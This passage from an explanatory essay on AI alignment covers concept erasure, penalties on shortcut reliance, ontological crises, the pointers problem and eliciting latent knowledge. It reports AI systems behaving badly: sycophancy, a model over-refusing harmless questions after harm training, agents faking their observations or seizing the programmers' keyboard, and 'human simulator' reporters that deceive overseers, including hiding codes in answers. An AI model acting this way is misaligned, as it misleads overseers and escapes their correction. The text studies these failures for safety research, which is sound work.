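He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the concept and the task are related, and the representation keeps any linear information about the task, the group averages cannot be equal both overall and within each diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE equalises them within each diagnosis, which leaves in place any information the diagnosis gives about the tube. It kept the linear detector at 0.865 and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes, with only 170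 X-rays that show a tube but no collapsed lung. On the face photographs, the variant helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly related.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed that linear probes can fail to detect gender across a whole set of biographies yet still detect it among the biographies of nurses alone. This may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues report for a classifier that predicts people's professions from such biographies. They measured the gap between the genders in how often the classifier recognised a person's true profession. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations.

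### Penalising reliance

To test how much language models rely on parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of seven models. For the smallest LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, presumably because it also destroyed other useful information. That method would therefore have exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

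A rule against reliance does not require erasure. Fel and colleagues, whose formula minimises the task loss R subject to a limit ε on the violation ω, measure reliance along a direction v in the representation:

ω = average of ν²

where ν is the effect of that direction on the answer. They consider several ways to compute ν. In the résumé example, the score was 2 × experience + w × gender, and v is the direction of the gender number. With w = −3 and equally many women and men, three of the measures work as follows.

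| Measure | What ν is | Violation ω |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes along v | 9 |
| Gradient × Input | That rate times the applicant's own gender number | 4.5 |
| Shuffle | The change in score after swapping in another applicant's gender number | 4.5 |

All three are zero when w = 0. Fel and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the last step is linear and the representation is fixed. They also prove that if some solution with the lowest possible task loss ignores v, training with any positive penalty selects such a solution.

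Penalising reliance on place resolves the ambiguity in the stars and moons example, where a model that used only shape (a = 6, b = 0) had the same loss as one that used only place (a = 0, b = 2). The penalty adds λb² to the loss, which is 0 for the first model and 4λ for the second.

### Which direction to penalise

The concept enters the formula only through v, so the rule can be no more precise than that direction.

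The direction of a good probe is often a poor choice for v. In the toy example with background and brightness, changing the background from land to water changes only the first number, so the representation moves along (1, 0). The best probe for the background uses the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the brightness. Suppose the model's answer is the sum of the two numbers, background + 2 × brightness. This answer depends on the background, but a penalty along (1, −1) is zero because moving in that direction doesn't change the sum. The same penalty would penalize a model that uses only the second number, which contains no information about the background.

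Fel and colleagues therefore estimate v as the difference between the mean representation of examples with the concept and the mean of those without it, scaled to length 1. In a test with bird photographs and a fixed representation, penalising this direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the direction of an ordinary probe. Penalising the direction that best predicts the background by least squares gave only 61% to 63%.

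The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If all the women in a sample are nurses and all the men are engineers, the "gender" direction is partly a direction for nursing. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same birds on both backgrounds. A firm cannot easily collect pairs of résumés that differ only in gender, for the reasons given earlier.

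### Birds on the wrong background

The bird photographs come from Waterbirds, which tests whether a network can distinguish water birds from land birds. Fel and colleagues built a version in which all 2,066 training photographs show water birds on water or land birds on land, so a network could predict the labels equally well from the bird or the background. They tested the networks on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is a network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

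They trained all the weights of DINOv2, a pretrained image model. They estimated the background direction from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, without labels for which were water birds, and recalculated it every 100 training steps. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties, averaged over three runs.

The improvement is large, but it depends on information that the training set lacked. Someone had to know that the background was the shortcut and supply 128 photographs that isolate it. The ordinary network must also have learned something about birds, since a network that used only the background would have misclassified every bird shown on the wrong background.

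Fel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the shortcut. They trained a linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at the image features that best separated the two groups and rated how likely each was to be something other than evidence of disease. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training. In several versions, penalising reliance on the features Claude marked as suspect raised it to at least 56.0%, the level the classifier reached when trained on balanced data. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The penalty depended on Claude's idea of what counts as evidence of a collapsed lung.

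### Unused, absent or in another form

A network that stops making mistakes because of the background may still represent it. Fel and colleagues' bird experiments ended in three different states.

| State of the background | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | Finds it | Finds it | Gradient penalty at the last layer |
| Absent | Fails | Fails | Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer |
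| In another form | Fails | Finds it | LEACE at layer 9 |

The two penalties differ because Gradient × Input multiplies two quantities, which in the résumé example are the weight w and the applicant's gender number. Training can reduce their product by making w zero, so the model no longer uses gender, or by making the gender number zero for everyone, so the model no longer represents it. With the bird photographs, the land and water versions of each class merged under the Gradient × Input penalty. Under the Gradient penalty they stayed apart, and a probe trained beforehand could still identify the background almost perfectly.

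"Absent" here means that none of the probes tried could detect the background. At the last layer, this is fairly strong evidence of absence, because the nonlinear probe was more powerful than the part of the network that computes the answer.

The third state appeared when they applied LEACE at layer 9 while the whole network continued to train. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUC of 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe had 0.59, both close to chance, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. As in the example with four photographs, the land and water groups had the same average but spread in different directions. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers. At layer 9, the penalties reached worst-group accuracies of 85.9% to 93.8%, higher than LEACE and the other erasure methods.

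A network can follow the rule "do not rely on the background" either by encoding the background without using it or by not encoding it at all. The rule "do not encode the background" allows only the latter. An auditor who checks the erased layer with a linear probe cannot tell whether the background is gone or still encoded in a form the probe cannot detect, in which case the network may still be using it. A firm that wants to keep checking its résumé screener for bias may prefer that gender stay readable but unused, because erasing it would remove the information the monitor reads.

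### Penalties in language models

Fel and colleagues applied the same method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. One stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, makes the language model OLMo 3 much more likely to change its answer when a user objects. A language model used as a judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and filtering the data helped little. Using Gradient × Input to penalise reliance on a sycophancy direction kept the model about as sycophantic as it was before this stage, while it still gained the other abilities that the stage normally produces. Shuffle and some other measures did not work here, although all of the measures are equivalent in the linear case.

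To reduce harmful content, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a reward for answers that scored low along a direction separating harmful from safe text. On a standard set of harmful requests, the harmfulness of its answers, as rated by a separate judge, fell from 0.70 to 0.01. But the share of harmless test questions it answered also fell, from 98% to 80%. With much longer training, its answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also score low for harm.

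## Goals defined in terms the agent later replaces

In the cases so far, the designers' words referred to something in the model, even if it was the wrong thing. An agent that keeps learning can also discard the part of its model that its goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers taught it classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so they wrote its goal in terms of atoms. If the agent later switches to quantum physics, its new model of the world may not contain atoms, and it is no longer obvious how the goal applies.

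The programmers give the agent a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's original ontology, O₀, and the agent chooses the actions with the highest expected value of U. Once the agent comes to believe that another ontology, O₁, describes the world better, it has to evaluate states that U does not cover. The programmers could forbid it to change its ontology, but that would make it much less capable. They may also be unable to write a new utility function for O₁, because they may not understand an ontology that the agent learned for itself.

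### A corridor with one place too many

De Blanc's solution translates each new state into the old ontology and applies the old utility function to the result. The translation, φ, is stochastic, so it can turn one new state into a mixture of old ones, such as half "place 2" and half "place 3". The new state's utility is the average utility over the mixture.

The method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The translation must depend only on these tables, not on the names of the states.

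To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two should allow each model to simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. In symbols,

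φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁

and likewise with the two models exchanged. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra translation in the observation terms, which does not fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows the paper's text.)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two sides are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂ [P(i)/Q(i)]

Here P is a model's own prediction and Q is the prediction obtained by translation. The divergence is zero if they agree, and large if something likely under P is unlikely under Q. De Blanc adds up the divergences for every starting state and action, and for the observations, in both directions. The best pair of translations is the one with the smallest total.

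In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. Its best result from ten runs was as follows.

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
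|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The old goal gives 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the rest, so the translated goal gives 1 to new place 5 and 0 to the rest. The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The fit is poorer in the middle. Suppose the agent is in new place 3 and moves right, which takes it to new place 4. The old model starts from an even mixture of places 2 and 3, which the move turns into an even mixture of place 3 and the right end. Old place 3 translates back to new place 4 with a probability of 71.5%, so the correct result gets a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 36%. This adds about 1.5 bits to the total divergence. Translating new place 3 into the old ontology and back returns it to itself only 28% of the time, so De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers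 a state is true of the two ends but not of new place 3.

The goal in the example happens to concern a place that the agent can recognise by sight. If the goal had been to stand in the third place from the left, the right action would have been less clear. That place is also the second from the right in the old corridor, but in the new corridor the two are different places. The translation gives a utility of 1 to the second from the right and 0.496 to the third from the left. The agent would therefore go to the second from the right, although nothing in the original goal favoured counting from that side.

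A method that uses only the structure of the models also can't distinguish states that behave alike. Suppose both models include a sealed box containing either a diamond or a piece of glass, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on which it is. A translation that swaps diamond and glass then fits exactly as well as the correct one.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally infeasible for large ontologies. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or agents that gain new sensors or motors.

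### Diamonds without carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a website that explained problems in AI alignment, describes a thought experiment in which programmers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They choose diamond because its definition seems exact: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so efficiency doesn't matter.

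An agent's designers face two difficulties in specifying a goal about diamonds. With an *unknown representation*, they know exactly what a diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's internal model. With an *unknown substrate*, they do not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They might define a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, but protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something undiscovered.

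AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, illustrates how programmers may not know how an agent represents the world. It considers every computer program that could predict its sensory input and gives more weight to shorter programs. The programmers understand each program's output, because it has to match the signal from the agent's webcam, but the calculations that produce it can take any form. A program might even simulate a universe whose inhabitants have learned to predict the signal, in which case the programmers would have to search the inhabitants' thoughts to find the concept "diamond".

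In Arbital's example, the programmers can read the agent's model perfectly, which isolates the problem of the unknown substrate. They know about atoms but not nuclei, and they require the agent to describe every possible universe as a collection of atoms. A carbon atom is written as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four 6s.

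Then the agent runs experiments that reveal nuclear and quantum physics. Its hypotheses are all about universes made of indivisible atoms, so none can describe the results directly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is that the universe contains an enormous computer, made of such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds the webcam shows are only part of a simulation and don't count. The agent therefore tries to increase the number of diamonds outside the imagined computer. Arbital notes that it is not obvious how such an agent would behave.

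Letting the agent consider quantum universes doesn't solve the problem if the utility function finds no 6s in them and returns 0. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe and gives the atomic computer a one-in-a-million chance. Making a billion real diamonds would be worth 0.999999 × 0 = 0, while an action that would create a single diamond outside the computer would be worth 0.000001 × 1. The agent would prefer the second action, so its choices would depend only on the remote possibility that the atomic computer exists, even though its beliefs about physics are right.

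The unknown representation is likely to cause trouble sooner. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics, and any such change can break a definition that depends on the old format. Ordinary training can also change a representation, though Fel and colleagues could keep their "background" direction up to date by recalculating it from example photographs.

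### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Intuitively, an agent that discovers nuclei should conclude that carbon atoms were always atoms with six protons, and count those. Arbital calls the task of making an agent do this *utility rebinding* and reports no known formula for it. De Blanc's method is arguably a candidate, though only for very small worlds.

Even the simple repair requires a choice about whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Most carbon is carbon-12, whose nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any amount of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Defining carbon by "six protons" includes carbon-14, while "six protons and six neutrons" excludes it. The old definition, in terms of indivisible atoms, fits both readings equally well, just as the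 emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue". The agent could know everything about both isotopes and still not know which reading to use, because that depends on what its programmers want.

A method for finding carbon can determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon without anyone noticing. Arbital suggests that programmers might describe what carbon should look like in any model, so that the agent can search for it again each time its model changes. The sample description asks for six of one kind of particle near six of a second kind and six of a third. These are evidently electrons, protons and neutrons, so the description excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

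Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether we should care about it as we care about people. Someone who had met only humans and rocks could easily apply the word "person". It becomes harder to apply once we learn that minds depend on brains with many parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the relevant parts and abilities but not others. For example, they can plan and feel empathy, but they don't have recursive language. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, we also decide how much chimpanzees matter, even if we don't mean to, and we can't settle that question by learning more about their brains.

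Economists have studied the related problem of how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, a principle that *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) attributes to Karni and Vierø, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. Someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow before hearing of hail should still think so afterwards. But according to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one of the key axioms behind the principle is that growing awareness does not change a person's risk preferences. This seems reasonable for hail, but it is less reasonable for someone who learns what minds consist of and may reconsider the value of familiar things as well as new ones. Even if the old preferences stay fixed, they do not determine how much a new kind of thing is worth.

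### Valuing things that may not exist

An AI that works for people faces a similar problem even if its own ontology never changes, because people's ontology may differ from it. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that people mostly value *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. We infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from the light that reaches our eyes. We care about the true values of these variables, not just our estimates. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily somewhere, and a comforting but false report would not fulfil that hope.

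A person chooses actions that maximise the expected value of u(X), where X stands for variables in the person's model of the world. The person wants u(X) itself to be high, not only their estimate of it. But X may not correspond to anything outside the model. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as success.

The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world or in another agent's model, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI meant to help a person: its predictions may be poor if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not define the things the person values.

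The problem seems harder for some concepts than for others. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the next, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world would recognise them. Wentworth's later work on "natural latents" tries to make this idea precise. For concepts that match nothing real, *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes what people do when someone asks a question based on a mistaken picture of the world. They can translate their answers into that person's terms or try to redirect the question to something that exists. An AI that redirected people's values would again be making a choice on their behalf.

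Learning values from people's judgments doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. The person ranks other worlds low because their pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

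The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. But people can't foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world. For example, a premodern thinker could hardly have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

People's own choices reveal even less. Suppose a woman's utility is

u = her friend's happiness + k × a stranger's happiness

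and nothing she does will ever affect the stranger. She will make the same choices whether k is 0, 1 or 100, so no amount of observation can tell an AI how much she cares about the stranger. An AI that can affect the stranger needs to know.

In a review published with Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy compares the pointers problem to de Blanc's ontological crisis and sketches a formal answer. People revise their models of the world as they learn, so their values have to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to accept. Kosoy starts with a loose model of the things a person cares about, which leaves much of those things' behavior unspecified. Every detailed hypothesis must then include a map that connects its states to those of the loose model. The map resembles de Blanc's φ, but it is part of the hypothesis from the start, so the agent never has to search for one after a crisis.

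The drawback is that the loose model can never change. Kosoy argues that it is loose enough to fit many possible worlds. If it were not, the agent could not consider the actual one, like the diamond maximizer that could only consider universes made of indivisible atoms.

### Goals about what the agent observes

One way to avoid ontological crises is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, because the format of that input stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, for example, maximizes a reward signal that is part of its input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. A diamond maximizer whose goal was to see pictures of diamonds could put them in front of its webcam.

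Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes an argument by Ring and Orseau that such agents would generally deceive themselves. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of the box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

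value of using the box ≥ P
value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

With r = 0.8 and P = 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9, and not using it is worth at most 0.82. As the agent explores and becomes more certain that the box exists, using it becomes the better choice for any r below 1.

Designers could try to train the agent out of this. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski considers an agent that learns to build bridges using a classifier that recognises successful bridge-building in the agent's observations. The agent could satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can train the classifier on examples of this trick, labelled as failures, but they cannot foresee every other trick, especially if the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

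### Goals about a model the agent has learned

Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of that model. The designers write a specification such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent matches it to structures in the model.

Hibbard illustrates this with a world of three on/off variables. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The hidden variable always equals the value that one of the visible ones had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. The agent can also replace its observations with false ones, but it would then have to rely on the variables' regular pattern, which has a 1% chance of breaking at each step and so only about a 60% chance of lasting 50 steps. The agent therefore has a reason not to falsify its observations. Hibbard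 adds that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything.

The weak point is matching the specification to the learned model. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, but expects that human designers will usually know enough about the world to avoid this. That may well be true for John Smith, but the programmers of the diamond maximizer also thought they knew enough, and their specification matches nothing in a quantum model.

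Demski considers replacing the written specification with labelled examples. The agent would keep its model of the world separate from a classifier that recognises bridge-building in that model's state. When the model changes, the agent retrains the classifier on the original examples, so it can handle an ontological crisis without new labels. A new attempt to fake a bridge with a video should also fail, because the model would contain no bridge.

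But the examples fit "building a bridge" no better than they fit a second category, "being one of the situations that people labelled as building a bridge for this system". More examples can't separate the two, because any new case that someone labels as building a bridge belongs to both categories, and any case labelled as something else belongs to neither. In the earlier example of stars and moons, researchers could expose the shortcut by moving the shapes, but here labelling a new case also determines whether it belongs to the second category.

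Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. The system would then have to present its hypotheses in a form people can understand, which is itself an unsolved problem.

### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask the people who wrote it. This would be the natural way to decide whether carbon-14 should count, since only they can say. Arbital favors asking over having the agent pursue a weighted mixture of the possible meanings.

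But the agent has to identify its programmers before it can ask them. If its goal describes programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and it now believes that the world consists of quantum fields, it may not find any programmers. The safeguard then fails for the same reason as the goal. Defining the programmers as whoever types at a certain keyboard avoids this, but it turns the safeguard back into a goal about sensory input, which the agent could satisfy by controlling the keyboard.

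A commenter on Arbital's article thinks this worry comes from an artificial example, because nobody would seriously write code that defines "programmer" as an arrangement of atoms. The agent would learn the word from experience, and whatever process taught it the word could teach it again under a new theory of physics. More likely, the agent's idea of a programmer would simply adjust along with its other beliefs, as ours did when physicists discovered quantum mechanics. The commenter regards hand-written definitions as a dead end even for diamonds, but agrees that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

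The reply is convincing for hand-written definitions but less convincing for learned ones, and today's language models do learn their words from examples. Relearning "programmer" from the original examples could produce "whoever appears in these examples", as with the bridges. An agent could also keep an accurate concept of its programmers and never use it in its goal, just as the driving network had a perfect pedestrian detector that was not connected to the brakes. And the programmers can only give a useful answer about carbon-14 if the agent notices that there is something to ask, which an agent that has already settled on "six protons" would not.

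## Asking a model what it knows when its concepts differ from ours

People could question a model in their own words about the things they care about, rather than wait for an agent to ask them questions. The model's answers would help only if they reflected what it has learned about the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to give such answers. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary security system.

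### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery, and an AI operates the machinery. The main part of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

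Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. One sequence might stop a robber, and another might let the robber leave with the diamond while a screen in front of the camera displays a picture of it. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so people give both a good rating.

But to predict the second video correctly, the predictor must have inferred that there would be a screen. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions like "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

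Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on a race between new sensors and an AI that searches for ways around them. They give no formal definition of what a model "knows". They count an answer as a failure only if the question is about something concrete, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model uses the correct information to predict what the camera will show. This excludes borderline questions, such as whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14.

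### Two reporters with the same training loss

For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people who label its videos all reason with Bayes nets. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones that depend directly on it, and probabilities that describe these dependencies. Someone who observes a few of the variables can calculate the probabilities of the rest, which is called inference.

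A person's net might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The designers want a reporter called the *direct translator*, which searches these points for the diamond and converts the result into one of the person's three values.

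The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then uses the person's net to calculate what a person would conclude from them. Suppose a person thinks that robbers succeed in 10% of cases, and that 1% of successful robbers leave the camera showing a diamond. When the video shows a diamond, the person's probability of a theft is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.001

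so the human simulator answers that the diamond is in the room. If the predictor has calculated that the actions will raise a screen and leave the pedestal empty, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone.

People are always right in the training cases, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies those mistakes. Only cases in which the video fools people would distinguish the two reporters, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

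Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works whatever the network learns, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails. The case can be unrealistic, and a real network is unlikely to consist of one tidy Bayes net. They present the work as a game in which a "builder" proposes methods and a "breaker" looks for counterexamples.

### Where ontology mismatch comes in

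The builder first tries to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video knowing what happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get them right. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

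AI assistants might be able to teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants might be honest and competent, but they want a solution that takes little more computing power than training the predictor alone, and explaining the predictor's knowledge to people could take far more.

A speculative method called *imitative generalization* is meant to avoid this drawback by searching directly for the change to a person's Bayes net that most improves the person's predictions. Ideally, the new net would add variables for things like transistors and keep the ones for diamonds and robbers. In the worst case, the net that predicts best no longer contains the familiar variables, so people could use it to predict the video but not to label anything else. The diamond maximizer had the same difficulty with its goal when it adopted quantum physics.

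Christiano and colleagues use the term *ontology identification* for finding how such a net corresponds to a person's. They think the right correspondence might be obvious to people who could watch the net run. But they cannot say how people would recognise it in an arbitrary net, and searching for whatever gives convincing answers could again produce the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, calls this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's the core difficulty. The full report is less definite, because Christiano and colleagues did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining problem. Much of the rest comes from predictors that develop goals or learning processes of their own.

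In the usual example of a mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the AI represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues consider this example useful but not very likely. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do, forecasting social changes from principles about how ideas spread without representing what any individual believes or wants.

They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's calculations don't correspond to a higher or lower level of description, or to anything else a person would recognise as a concept. Their evidence is that people who looked inside the large language models of 2021 recognised some of the calculations but failed to recognise many others. They leave open whether those models mostly used human concepts in a form nobody had yet deciphered, or performed some calculations in ways that have no short explanation.

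### Penalties meant to exclude the human simulator

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, designers can try to separate them by how they work internally. Both have the same loss on the questions, so adding a penalty to the loss would by itself determine which one training favors. Each penalty that Christiano and colleagues consider is based on something the human simulator seems to need and the direct translator does not.

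A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the predictor's model can keep growing, while the person's has a fixed size. If the predictor works with fields, the translator may have to get from fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to solid objects before it can count the people in a room. At some point, translating becomes more complicated than simulating a person.

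**Computation time.** Similarly, the human simulator must run inference through the person's whole net to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up. But in a predictor with ten trillion variables, even a lookup could be slow. The translator can use hard inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow with the predictor. The advantage disappears if the training questions need only easy inference or are impossible to answer. For example, if the video shows an encrypted message, neither reporter can read it. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as more hopeful than the one for complexity, because someone might find training questions hard enough that translating takes less computation than simulating the person.

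The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the video. Designers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, which should discourage it from relying on the video. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only later takes the diamond. At the moment of tampering, the predictor has enough information to determine what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it has established either the truth or what people will believe can answer sooner than an honest one, and it will wrongly say that the diamond is safe.

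**Working with many predictors.** The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in any other net. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors, and designers could penalise it for that. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers otherwise. This requires storing a description of the predictor, but the description can be short even if the predictor is enormous. For example, a physics simulation may contain a huge number of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

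People could also check whether the reporter's answers are consistent across cases. Suppose two nearly identical sequences of actions both involve tampering, but only one of the videos shows it. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a person. But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass people's checks. The effort this takes depends mostly on the people and their checks, so with a large enough predictor, it may be easier than translating what the predictor knows into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might make honesty the easiest strategy.

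### The 2022 prizes

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples already published. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The center then described a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

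| Proposal | Why it might favor the direct translator | How a dishonest reporter could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | True answers carry useful information | It hides a code in its answers to questions people can't check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes little | What people believe can change abruptly | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
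| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | It needs only the facts about the diamond | What people will believe may take even less reading |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression removes the details of the video | The best compression may describe what people would believe |
| Change one answer inside the predictor and rerun it | Honest answers should have sensible consequences | It treats the change as an instruction about what to pretend |
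| Train reporters for a series of stronger and stronger predictors | An honest reporter needs only small updates | A stronger predictor may add a wholly new way of predicting |
| Let the predictor pass work to a model of human reasoning | Only a true description gets useful work done | It invents a scene with a computer that runs the calculation it needs |

The proposal about abrupt changes starts from a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then halves the time on each later attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody sees it move. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then suddenly reports that all is well on the tenth.

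Some of these counterexamples depend on further pessimistic assumptions, for instance that a reporter can hide a code inside a consistent story with little computation. They show that the proposed training would not prevent a network from becoming a human simulator, but not how often this would happen.

### Finding truth through consistency

Researchers began with the simpler question of whether they could find what a language model knows when its answers are wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without any labels. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's representation of each. They subtracted the average "Yes" representation from every "Yes" representation, and did the same for "No", to remove the difference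 caused by the last word. A linear probe then assigned each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains the probe to minimise the average of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text would achieve that, but the second term then adds a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other has no loss.

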